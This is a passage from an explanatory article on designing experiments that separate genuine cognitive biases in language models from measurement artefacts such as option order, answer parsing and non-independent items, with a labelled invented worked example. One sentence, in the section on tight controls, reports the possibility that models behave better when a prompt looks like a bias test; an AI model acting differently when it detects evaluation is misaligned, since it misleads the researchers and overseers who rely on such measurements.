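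The optimism also depended on the prompt. With the original prompt, the base model approved 81% of the weak proposals and 92.5% of the strong ones, a gap of 11.5 points. With a more aggressive prompt, it approved only 1.3% of the weak proposals and 3.4% of the strong ones, a gap of about 2 points. It now looked far too pessimistic, and it was slightly worse at telling the two groups apart.

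## Designs that separate bias from measurement error

Each safeguard in a bias experiment catches only some errors, so the six steps below combine the safeguards in the order a researcher would use them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) recommends many of the same precautions.

### Step 1: state the standard and the predicted direction

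Before collecting data, the researcher writes down which answers count as errors and which way the bias shifts people's answers. This makes it harder to call any difference a humanlike bias after seeing it. Even a single bias, such as framing, can shift answers in different directions. In the disease question, describing the outcomes as deaths makes people more willing to gamble. Giving a treatment's failure rate instead of its success rate usually makes people less willing to choose it. If the researcher predicted only "a framing effect", either result would fit.

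The two wordings must also mean the same thing. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that different answers are not evidence of failure if a reader could legitimately understand the wordings differently.

Mohammadi advises researchers to list every planned change to the prompt and say whether it only rewords the question or should change the answer. Otherwise, they can keep rewording the prompt until an effect appears. The plan should also name a few main comparisons, since a long list of tests will produce some false positives by chance.

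A plan cannot reveal a flaw in the design, since a researcher can commit in advance to a bad experiment.

### Step 2: run the analysis on simulated answers

The null simulation, introduced earlier for streaks, works for any bias score. If simulated models without the bias still score as biased, the error comes from the statistic, the design or the rules for discarding answers.

A simulation can reveal only the problems that the researcher builds into it. If every simulated model answers at random, an order effect will go unnoticed. At least one simulated model should favour the first option, and another should refuse more often under one of the two wordings.

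### Step 3: cross the wording with order and labels

Crossing two wordings, two orders and two ways of assigning the labels gives eight prompts per item. A preference for a position or a letter then cannot create a difference between wordings. This design does not test other features of the prompt, and a real effect can still be hidden if a model chooses by position regardless of content, so the researcher also reports how often each model gave the same letter in both orders.

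### Step 4: read each answer in two ways

Researchers can read a model's answers in two ways. For example, the model can fill in a form while a person or an LLM judge reads its full reply without seeing the form. If the two readings give different bias scores, the researcher examines the replies on which they disagree. Won and colleagues recorded one incident in which a contaminated answer-reading program made a model look uncommitted when it was not.

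Two readings of a reply can contain the same mistake, such as recording a raw percentage as an option number, so people need to check a sample of replies against the questions. The researcher should also report refusals separately for each wording.

### Step 5: add a neutral rewording and a matched control

A neutral rewording, like the typing errors described earlier, measures how much answers vary when nothing relevant has changed. Mohammadi explains that repeating the same prompt cannot measure this, because the model's probabilities change only when the text does.

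*Framing Matters* (2026) used paraphrases as the baseline for three kinds of framing. Value-laden narration changed answers 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, and a framing called "temporal slice" did so 9 points more often. Vivid storytelling changed answers no more often than paraphrasing did, so a study without the baseline could have reported it as a third framing effect.

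A neutral change is a fair baseline only if it alters the prompt about as much as the change under test. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) compared different ways of presenting two conflicting instructions. Changing the presentation shifted the distribution of answers by 0.24 to 0.34, depending on the model, while paraphrasing shifted it by 0.02 to 0.08, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. However, the paraphrases replaced only a connecting phrase, so the baseline may be too low.

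A matched control keeps everything the same except the supposed cause of the bias. For self-preference, the control was another model's wrong answer to the same question. For framing, it can be a version of the problem that states both the lives saved and the deaths. Matching does not control for differences that the researcher did not think of.

In Mohammadi's design, testing one edit takes two prompts, but testing every combination of ten edits and a price change takes 2,048.

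### Step 6: treat items as the independent units

Repeated answers to one item share its topic, difficulty and wording. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), counting them as independent leaves the estimate unchanged but shrinks the standard error by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of repeats. With 100 answers per item, the confidence interval can be about ten times too narrow.

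The solution in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is to average the answers to each item first. In a bias experiment, the researcher then takes the difference between the two versions of each item and calculates

standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √(number of items)

Collecting more answers per item makes the average score more precise, but only up to a point. Suppose the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0% to 100% across items. Miller calculates that two answers per item instead of one reduce the variance of the average score by a third, and six reduce it by five ninths. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Setting the temperature to 0 does not help, because every item then scores 0 or 1, which triples the variance between items.

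*AMEL* (2026) gives an example from a bias study with 8,387 scores on 63 items. Scores on the same item had a correlation of only 0.066, but each item had about 133 scores. The effective number of scores is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of scores per item and ρ is their correlation. The 8,387 scores were therefore equivalent to fewer than 900 independent ones. Adding more scores on the same 63 items could not raise the effective number above 63/0.066, or about 955.

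*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports 3,280 responses to two equivalent wordings of one scenario. The share choosing option B was 4.3% with one wording and 68.8% with the other. Unusable replies cannot explain this gap, which would still be 58.5 percentage points if all of them had gone against the effect. But one scenario can't show how much the effect varies between scenarios.

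Treating items as units does not protect against a flaw that all the items share, such as a common template. Items can also be related to each other. When Miller accounted for the many questions in a reading test that shared passages, the standard error tripled.

### A framing experiment with invented numbers

In this example with invented numbers, a researcher writes 12 dilemmas like the disease question and collects 200 answers to each wording of each dilemma. The certain option is listed first in the lives-saved wording and second in the deaths wording. The model chooses it 66% of the time in the lives-saved wording and 46% in the deaths wording, a framing effect of 20 points. Treating all 4,800 answers as independent gives a 95% interval of about 17 to 23 points.

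A null simulation would have exposed the problem. A simulated model that ignores the wording but chooses the certain option 64% of the time when it comes first and 48% when it comes second would show a "framing effect" of 16 points.

The researcher repeats the experiment with order and labels crossed, again collecting 200 answers per wording and dilemma. Averaged over the labels, the shares choosing the certain option are:

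| | Certain option first | Certain option second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 66% | 50% | 58% |
| Deaths | 62% | 46% | 54% |
| Difference | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |

The original 20 points consisted of 4 points from the wording and 16 from the order. The next question is whether the 4 points are reliable. Treating all answers as independent gives an interval of 1.2 to 6.8 points, which excludes zero. But the effect differs greatly between the 12 dilemmas:

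22, 18, 14, 10, 8, 6, 2, 0, −2, −6, −10, −14

1. The average is 48/12, or 4 points.
2. The standard deviation is 11.1 points, so the standard error is 11.1/√12, or 3.2.
3. For 12 items, the 95% interval extends 2.20 standard errors either way, from −3 to 11 points.

The multiplier is 2.20 instead of the usual 1.96 because there are so few items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual intervals when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. The sign-flip test described by Ritzwoller and colleagues is a useful check. If the wording has no effect and the differences are symmetric around zero, each difference was equally likely to be positive or negative. Of the 4,096 possible combinations of signs, 526 give an average of at least 4 points, so p = 0.13.

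Suppose also that both ways of reading the answers give a framing effect of 4 points, but replacing "programme" with "plan" moves the average by 3. The framing effect is then only 1 point larger than the effect of an irrelevant change in wording.

The researcher has neither shown that the model has a framing bias nor ruled out an effect as large as 11 points. Unlimited answers to the same 12 dilemmas would narrow the interval only to about −2 to 10. About 120 dilemmas with a similar spread would narrow it to 2 points either way.

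### A framing effect that survived most of these checks

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used many of these safeguards. They wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, careers and consumer rights, and set the chance of a good outcome at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. One version stated that chance ("80% chance of success"), and the other stated the corresponding chance of failure ("20% chance of not succeeding"). Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action.

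The recommendation differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases, with an interval of 30.5% to 34.4% calculated over scenarios. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 63%, and the other six models averaged about 27%. This measure ignores direction, but 92% of the changes were from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain" when the prompt stated the chance of failure. The models therefore became more cautious, as people usually do. Direct switches between "yes" and "no" made up only 0.63% of cases, so counting only these would have shown almost no framing effect.

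Zhang and colleagues ran further checks with three models and 32 of the scenarios. Repeating a prompt changed the answer in 7.1% of comparisons, while changing the frame changed it in 34.3%. Lin explains that some variation between repeats is normal even at temperature 0, because rounding in the computation can differ between calls and companies can update models without notice. Rewriting the prompts in a conversational style hardly changed the result.

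When both versions stated both probabilities, the rate of change fell to 6.7%, about the same as for repeated prompts. This confirms that the one-sided description caused most of the changes. The drop doesn't show that the models had learned to ignore framing, since both versions now gave the same information in the same format.

The word "not" may still be the cause, because it appeared only in the loss version. A third version that says "20% chance of failing" would separate a reaction to losses from a reaction to negation.

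### When the shift is a reasonable inference

A more basic problem can remain after all six steps. Gui and Toubia (2023) show in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that changing one detail of a prompt can change what a model infers about details the prompt leaves out. They asked GPT-4o-mini to act as a customer considering one of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the regular price.

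When asked to fill in missing details, the model gave a higher past price, a higher price for a competing product and a later expiry date if the product's price was higher. These guesses are reasonable because such things often go together in real shops, but the experiment was supposed to change only the price. In a survey of about 1,000 people, willingness to buy fell as the price rose, while in the model's answers it first rose and then fell.

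Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous prompt. The same text can be read as a question about what customers do when a shop happens to charge a price, P(Y | D), or what they do when an experimenter sets that price, P(Y | do(D)). Here Y is the purchase and D is the price. The answers differ because a shop's price carries information about its other products and its customers, while a price drawn at random does not. A model that gives a single answer to the prompt must be wrong about at least one of the questions.

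Bias experiments can have the same ambiguity. An adviser who mentions a 20% chance of failure instead of an 80% chance of success may be giving a warning, so a model that becomes more cautious may be responding sensibly. Varying the order and labels of the options in every combination does not resolve the ambiguity, because the warning is present in every version.

One remedy is to state the missing details, but this draws attention to them. When Gui and Toubia specified the price of a competing drink, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. In another test, as they increased the number of facts about each simulated customer from 14 to 30, the model's predictions became more accurate and then less accurate.

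Their preferred remedy is "unblinding", which means telling the model how the experiment works. The unblinded prompt explained that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer saw only one price. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the predicted share of buyers fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still large. Part of the improvement may come from a change of role, because the original prompt told the model to be a customer, while the unblinded prompt told it to be an expert who predicts customers' answers.

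Telling the model about the experiment removes blinding, which keeps participants from guessing what the researcher wants to see. The model may then recognise a famous bias and give the textbook answer. The expert role, in which the model predicts people's answers, would be even less suitable for a bias test, because accurate predictions include people's biases. A researcher can keep the model's role unchanged and run the experiment both with and without the explanation. If the bias persists when the model has been told that the detail is random, it is unlikely to come from a sensible inference from that detail. If the bias disappears, the explanation may have removed that inference or led the model to recognise the test.

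### Controls can remove a bias that users meet

People who ask a chatbot for advice do not reverse the options or state both probabilities. In the invented example, one health website might describe lives saved and list the certain programme first, while another describes deaths and lists it second. The model would recommend the certain programme at rates 20 percentage points apart on the two sites, even though only 4 of those points come from the framing. A researcher who reports only the 4 points would understate the difference users experience.

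Tight controls can also change the task. Lin warns that prompts with too many constraints measure how well a model follows instructions instead of what it tends to do. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that measured gender bias changed with the prompt. It also raised the possibility that models behave better when a prompt looks like a bias test.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, gave seven models three short tests of gender stereotypes about occupations. To compare these artificial tests with realistic use, they also measured the same kind of bias in bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and English exercises that the models wrote. The results of the short tests did not correspond to those of the writing tasks. The study concerns social stereotypes, so it does not show how well tests of anchoring or framing predict ordinary use,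 but the same comparison could be made for those biases.

Researchers therefore need to measure the effect both in a sample of ordinary prompts, to see what users encounter, and in the crossed experiment, to see how much of that effect the supposed cause explains.

### The model and the deployed product

A company builds a chatbot by adding a system prompt (instructions that the user normally does not see) to a language model, and it may also add web search, memory and filters. Researchers usually bypass these additions by sending requests to the model from a program, through a connection called an API. A bias found this way has been shown only for the model under those settings and may not appear in the chatbot.

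Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interfaces. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, including tests of social bias and sycophancy, scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. Errors in reading the answers are unlikely to explain the gap, because the study used the same procedure for both sets of replies, and that procedure agreed with a manual check on 98.7% of 1,280 items.

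Adding publicly circulated system prompts or changing the API's settings did not reliably close the gap. Companies do not disclose exactly which version of a model their chatbots use, so the gap may partly reflect different versions. An agent-style system prompt alone did change a model's pattern of choices in a controlled test by Won and colleagues.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) describes a design that tests the product as users find it. It compares the chat interface with the API, each with web search on and off, and leaves the other differences between them in place. This design can show how the product behaves but not which hidden component is responsible. To attribute a bias to the model itself, a researcher needs to use the API, which gives control over versions and settings.

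### What reviews of benchmarks found

Reviews of AI benchmarks suggest that many researchers skip basic checks. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. Most defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.

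The review covers papers up to 2024 and all kinds of benchmarks, so it does not show how often current bias studies have these problems. The experts also agreed only moderately in their judgments (0.52, where 1 is full agreement).

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested validity with data from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models similarly (convergent validity), and more similarly than benchmarks that measure different things (discriminant validity).

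Benchmarks with the same subject should rank models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks with different subjects. But safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked the models quite differently, and capability benchmarks often produced rankings about as similar across subjects as within them. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks with the same subject. Weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid, because a broad term such as "bias" can cover several distinct things.

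Accuracy scores on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, ranked the models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. A model could therefore improve its score by reasoning better without becoming less biased. Desai and colleagues note that this score is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models.

Researchers could apply the same checks to reasoning biases. An anchoring score should rank models similarly whether the models choose from a list or write a number, and the ranking should not simply follow their general accuracy.
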